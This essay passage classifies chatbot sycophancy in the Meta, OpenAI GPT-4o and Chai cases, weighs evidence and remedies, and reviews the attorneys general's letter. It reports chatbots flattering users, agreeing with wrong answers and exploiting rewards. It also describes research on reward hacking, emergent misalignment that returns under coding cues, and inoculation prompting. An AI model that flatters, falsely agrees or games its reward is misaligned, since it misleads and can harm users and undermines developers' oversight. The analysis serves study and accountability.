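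Every label needs a date, because the class can change once people know about the behaviour, even if the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a company adds a thumbs-up reward in March to get more useful comments on users' writing, and the chatbot starts praising bad poems. The praise is an exploit. In May a tester complains, and the managers release the next update without looking into it, so the praise is now also a disregarded risk. In June they confirm the problem but keep the version because it writes better code, which makes the praise an accepted side effect. By September the product team has noticed that praise brings users back and asks for more of it, so the praise is now an intended effect, as a means to retention.

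Assigning a label also requires choosing a goal to judge the behaviour against. In March the praise defeats the goal of giving useful comments, but it would serve a goal of retaining users. The praise is equally bad for the poets from March to September, so the classes do not rank behaviour by how much harm it does.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Training records are the best evidence. They include the reward weights, the test results for rival versions, and the messages in which managers approved a release. An investigator can use them together to answer all four questions, and staff usually wrote them before the company had to explain a scandal.

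Company papers and post-mortems come next. They often contain figures that nobody else has, but the company decides what to publish and how to summarise it. For example, the introduction to Meta's paper on Love reactions described the results more favourably than the paper's figures justified, and outsiders could notice this only because Meta published the figures.

Staff accounts generally rank below company papers because memories fade, some former employees have grievances, and few people can say from memory how much one reward signal contributed. But staff accounts can still be the better source on who knew what. Employees revealed the Slack channel about sycophancy and the reason for going back to GG, the March version of GPT-4o, neither of which OpenAI's post-mortem mentioned.

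The evidence is weakest when a reader has only the chatbot's outputs. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how ordinary users explain ChatGPT's flattery. The researchers searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They read the discussions and grouped the users' explanations.

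Some users blamed training, arguing that human raters reward answers that agree with them, so flattery is a side effect that nobody designed. Others were sure that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people engaged and subscribing, much as social networks do. A few held users responsible, either because the chatbot mirrors its user or because everyone's taste for validation shapes its behaviour. Under the five classes, people who had seen much the same flattery called it an exploit or an intended effect, or didn't blame the developer.

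One user offered apparent proof of intent, a passage from GPT-4o's system prompt instructing the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe". If the passage is genuine, it is useful evidence about the cause because it points to an instruction rather than a reward. It is weaker evidence of a wish to flatter, since its stated aim is natural conversation. Another user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and said versions after May became too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, this is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI reported, but they may have had a different version in mind.

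Noshin and colleagues can't say how common each explanation is. Their keyword count found that only about 0.05% of the discussion blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they describe such counts as estimates that miss many phrasings. The discussion also came from Reddit, whose users are younger, more Western and more interested in technology than most people. But the study shows that people who see a chatbot's answers can confidently reach opposite conclusions about why it gives them.

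Outputs can still show that a chatbot flatters people. Saved answers to the same prompts from before and after an update can also show when the flattery increased. An outsider who has only outputs can responsibly report these findings without assigning a class.

### Classifying the cases

The table applies the classes to the cases from Meta, OpenAI and Chai Research. HH is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

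| Behaviour and date | Reference goal | Class | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: cheerful tone, during the live test | Satisfaction that goes with retention | Intended effect, as a means | Fairly sure |
| Meta: lower helpfulness of the moderate version, during the live test | Helpfulness | Accepted side effect | Fairly sure |
| Meta: misplaced "bye" messages, during the live test | Satisfaction that goes with retention | Exploit | Sure |
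| HH: flattery, in training | Help for users, as in OpenAI's published rules | Exploit and disregarded risk | Doubtful |
| HH: flattery, at launch on 24–25 April 2025 | The same | Disregarded risk | Doubtful |
| GG: flattery, after the rollback of 28 April 2025 | The same | Accepted side effect | Doubtful |
| Chai: longer conversations, in its 2023 paper | Retention | Intended effect, as a means | Sure |

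Meta's researchers welcomed the cheerful tone but may not have planned it. The loss of helpfulness is a side effect, not an exploit, because it did nothing to earn more hearts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that Love and helpfulness generally went together, and attributes the loss to a limited optimisation budget, meaning that effort spent on raising one score is not available for another.

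HH is in doubt for training because it is unclear how much of the flattery the thumbs-up reward caused, and for the launch because it is unclear what the people who approved the release had heard. If they knew of specific complaints about flattery, the right label for the launch is "accepted side effect".

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that HH's training "exemplifies reward hacking" and also criticises OpenAI for going ahead despite recognised issues. The criticism of the training and the criticism of the company are compatible because they apply to different dates.

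It is fairly clear that OpenAI accepted the flattery in GG, but not that a user metric caused it. If something else caused it, GG would not be an example of a metric's side effect.

Chai's case is the simplest because the company openly pursued longer conversations to bring users back. Dependence on the chatbot would be a separate behaviour with its own row, but the published data are not enough to fill in that row.

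### Whether the classes excuse developers

Someone could object that words like "exploit" and "unforeseen failure" excuse developers by blaming the reward instead of the company. Companies do have a reason to prefer these labels, and their wording can spread. In December 2025, a coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Chai and other companies about sycophantic chatbots. They warned that giving human feedback too much influence in training can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer" (Attorneys General, 2025), and cited OpenAI's own post-mortem as their source.

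At least four of the states that signed the letter (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) were among the eight that sued OpenAI ten months later. According to Geo News, they alleged that ChatGPT is designed to be agreeable and engaging. OpenAI could cite the letter against them unless the attorneys general explain why their description changed. But both descriptions could be right if they refer to different times.

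The objection is a fair warning against using the labels loosely, but it is less convincing against the classes themselves, because none of them determines who should be held responsible for the harm. Even if the behaviour was an exploit, the developer still chose the reward and released the chatbot. Manufacturers, likewise, may have to recall a product for a fault that nobody foresaw.

According to Gizmodo, joint letters from attorneys general have no legal force, but they do put on record that the companies were warned. A company that received such a warning can hardly call ordinary flattery an unforeseen failure in 2026, though it could still make that claim about an effect that nobody had yet connected with flattery.

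### Whether anyone can know a developer's motives

A second objection is that any class that depends on intention is guesswork, because outsiders can't know what managers wanted. This is partly true, since nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the people who launched HH privately hoped that flattery would bring users back.

Most of the procedure, however, does not require knowing what anyone privately hoped. An experiment can establish the cause, emails and test reports show who received which information, and release dates show what the company did next. Only the metric's purpose requires a judgment about aims, and companies often state it, as Chai and Meta did. Where a company's statements and conduct conflict, the tests of intention in the previous section are based on conduct, such as whether staff tried to restore an effect after losing it.

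When the evidence can't decide between two classes, it is better to name both than to pick one. That is often enough to choose a response. Whether HH's flattery at launch was a risk OpenAI disregarded or a side effect it accepted, the company needed a test for sycophancy and someone who could stop the release based on the testers' judgment, and it later promised both.

### Repairing the reward

An exploit gives neither the developer nor the user what they want, so a technical fix may be enough. The easiest fix is to give the exploited signal less weight. Meta's researchers tried several weights on Love reactions and found that this limited the worst behaviour, though they consider the full problem unsolved.

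They also suggested training for hearts only when the helpfulness score stays high. The example of the plain, warm and flattering models shows how this differs from adding scores together. The warm model has 66 for approval and 53 for user benefit, while the flattering one has 72 and 41. If the company maximises approval + *k* × benefit, the warm model wins only if

66 + 53*k* > 72 + 41*k*, so *k* > 0.5.

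With a smaller *k*, the extra approval makes up for the lost benefit, and training favours flattery. If the company instead sets a floor, maximising approval only among models whose benefit is at least 50, it rules out the flattering model however much users like it. The company still has to measure benefit, and a model can exploit a bad measure of benefit just as it exploits a bad measure of approval.

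Meta's researchers list stronger reward models among the most promising directions, and more accurate ones would help where the predictions are wrong, as with Meta's twelfth character model. But the Love predictor was already accurate. It scored farewells highly because people do send hearts with them, and a perfect predictor would have done the same. The repair therefore has to change what counts as success, for example by giving no credit for a heart on a goodbye that the user didn't invite.

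A better reward model helps even less when the company has chosen the outcome. Irvine and colleagues trained versions of their reward model on between 62,000 and 24 million examples. The more data they used, the longer users talked, which was what Chai wanted. The increase reached about 50% over using no filter, though a change in input format accounted for about 14 percentage points of this. If some people keep talking because they have become dependent, a more accurate model will also be better at finding the responses that keep them talking. Better prediction only brings the reward closer to the metric, so any gap between the metric and the user's interest will remain while the company is content with the metric.

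A developer should also be careful about how it checks a repair. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models to write insecure code without telling the user, which made the models behave badly on unrelated subjects. They then tried to undo this by training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. A model trained on all 10,000 gave no bad answers to the standard test questions, but bad answers returned when it was told to answer in the form of Python code, which resembled the original training.

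These were small experiments, and insecure code is very different from flattery. Still, a company that has retrained a flattering chatbot would be wise to test it not only on a general benchmark but also on conversations like the ones that earned the thumbs-ups, such as those about quarrels with a partner or business ideas. The same testing would be wise after adding good examples to the training data. In another of the experiments, models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code looked nearly harmless on the standard questions but not on questions with a coding cue.

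### What changes when a model has permission to hack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a fix that changes the instructions a model receives in training but not the reward. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Anthropic found this in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the wider misbehaviour remained on some tests that gave them tasks to carry out.

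The researchers then told the model during training that the hack was acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90% in later tests without that instruction. Anthropic has started using the method, known as inoculation prompting, when training its Claude models. The proposed explanation is that a model learns in pre-training to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating also strengthens that other conduct, but much less when the cheating is permitted.

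This finding could matter for approval training if rewarding flattery also changes a model's other behavior, for instance by making it more willing to state falsehoods in general. A developer might then limit this effect by telling the model during training that this particular user wants praise. But Anthropic's result concerned cheating on coding tasks and does not show that the method works for thumbs-up rewards.

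*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a maths problem and the chatbot praises the user, confirms the solution and works through it. Because the user was right in every training conversation, the model learned to agree with users who were wrong as well. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts and removed it for the tests.

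Most instructions that said the user was correct made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the original kind of problem. The wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced the amount of praise, but mostly left agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. Inoculating a model against excessive praise may therefore do nothing about false agreement, which is usually the more harmful part of sycophancy.

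Wichers and colleagues used fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas a thumbs-up reward normally works through reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. That difference may matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. Training on GPT-4.1's own answers reduced the resulting misalignment but did not eliminate it. When the instruction appeared again in testing, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model.

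A developer can avoid giving a coding model the training instruction again, but a chatbot's users often ask for encouragement, and some of their requests would probably resemble an instruction such as "this user wants praise". Nobody has shown that such requests would bring back the wider misbehaviour, though this is an obvious thing to test.

Even if inoculation worked perfectly, it would change only what else the model learns from a flawed reward. The reward would still favour flattery, and an A/B test based on return visits would still select the version that flatters best. Telling a model that flattery is acceptable is a training technique, and it is irrelevant to whether the company should accept flattery in the product.

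### Limiting and disclosing accepted harm

If a developer has a decent reason to keep a version with a known side effect, it needs a limit on the harm, and that limit should cover the people most at risk as well as the average user. Suppose a company requires user benefit to average at least 50. An update raises benefit to 51 for 98% of users and cuts it to 10 for the other 2%. The average is 0.98 × 51 + 0.02 × 10, or about 50.2, so the update passes even though one user in fifty is much worse off.

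OpenAI has shown that a company can at least estimate the size of such groups. According to the New York Times report in Khaleej Times, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. By its estimate, some 560,000 people, or 0.07% of users, wrote things that might indicate psychosis or mania. About twice that share, 0.15%, may have been unusually attached to ChatGPT. These estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some would have been ill anyway. A company could still track whether users in these groups do worse after an update, and withdraw the update if they do.

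Disclosure lets other people judge the tradeoff. When OpenAI went back to GG, it could have announced that the restored version still flattered users too much, that it was keeping this version for the gains in maths and coding, and when it expected to replace it. Users seeking personal advice could then have been more careful, and critics could have debated whether the gains justified the flattery.

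The attorneys general asked companies for several measures of this kind: publishing the results of sycophancy tests before each release, keeping a public log of incidents and corrections, promptly notifying users who had been exposed to harmful flattery, and permanently displaying a warning on the screen where people type. The warning is probably the weakest measure, since people who enjoy praise have little reason to believe that a general notice applies to them. Users would find it harder to ignore a message about a specific conversation they had, but such messages would also be more difficult to get right.

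When a company disregards a risk, the appropriate response is to make checking someone's job. The letter asks companies to name the executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases, to judge their performance on safety as well as growth or revenue, and to protect employees who raise concerns. A month earlier, Georgetown Law (2025) suggested that companies publish their approval process for releases and document who authorised each one. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, there would be much less argument about who knew what before HH was released.

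When a failure is unforeseen, the developer's main duties are to notice it, fix it and tell other developers. Meta told other developers by publishing its account of the goodbyes. Anyone who now trains a chatbot on heart reactions has good reason to expect the same problem, so if it happens elsewhere, it should be classed as a disregarded risk.

### Changing the goal and who decides it

If the behaviour is an intended effect, the reward is working as designed and the remedy has to apply to the people who chose it. The letter's sixth request, to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", is meant to do this. Georgetown Law's earlier list uses the same wording. Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) puts the coalition behind the letter at 42 attorneys general.

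The request makes more sense if sycophancy serves a goal companies chose than if it is, as the letter explains it, an unintended result of too much human feedback. Companies could correct that result by giving feedback less weight, without changing their management structure. But the letter also describes sycophantic outputs as dark patterns and mentions manipulating users to increase retention, and it makes sense to ask who is in charge if that is the problem.

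The attorneys general do not specify what separation would involve. A modest version would give the power to block a release to a safety team that reports to no one with a growth target. This might have stopped HH, since good user metrics outweighed the Model Behavior team's doubts. However, those metrics measured users' preferences and return visits, which OpenAI treats as signs of usefulness, not as revenue. A separation rule would therefore need to cover engagement and retention as well as revenue.

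It would also need to cover the choice of metrics, because a company's goal can shift without anyone formally deciding to change it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI began to track hourly, daily and monthly use in early 2023. This was controversial among staff, who had until then cared more about whether a demonstration impressed people. Two years later, the rate at which users returned was an important measure of an update. Nobody in this account decides that retention should shape the chatbot's personality. Requiring a named person to approve each metric and write down its purpose would make such a shift visible. Investigators could later judge the chatbot's behaviour against that purpose.

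A veto can remove the worst versions, but a product team that wants return visits will keep producing versions as flattering as the veto allows. Changing the goal would mean choosing between acceptable versions on different grounds, such as whether users still think the advice was good a month later. A company that does this may lose some users to more flattering competitors, which is a reason to doubt that companies will do it voluntarily and an argument for applying the same rule to all of them.

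Outsiders can make part of the decision. The attorneys general asked for independent audits that regulators can review, and for researchers to be able to test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Users can also decide some things, and OpenAI now lets them choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Choice works well for tone but less well for false agreement, because people who pick a friendly chatbot haven't asked it to endorse their mistakes.

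The letter gave companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes. In the first responses, reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the officials' concerns, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment.
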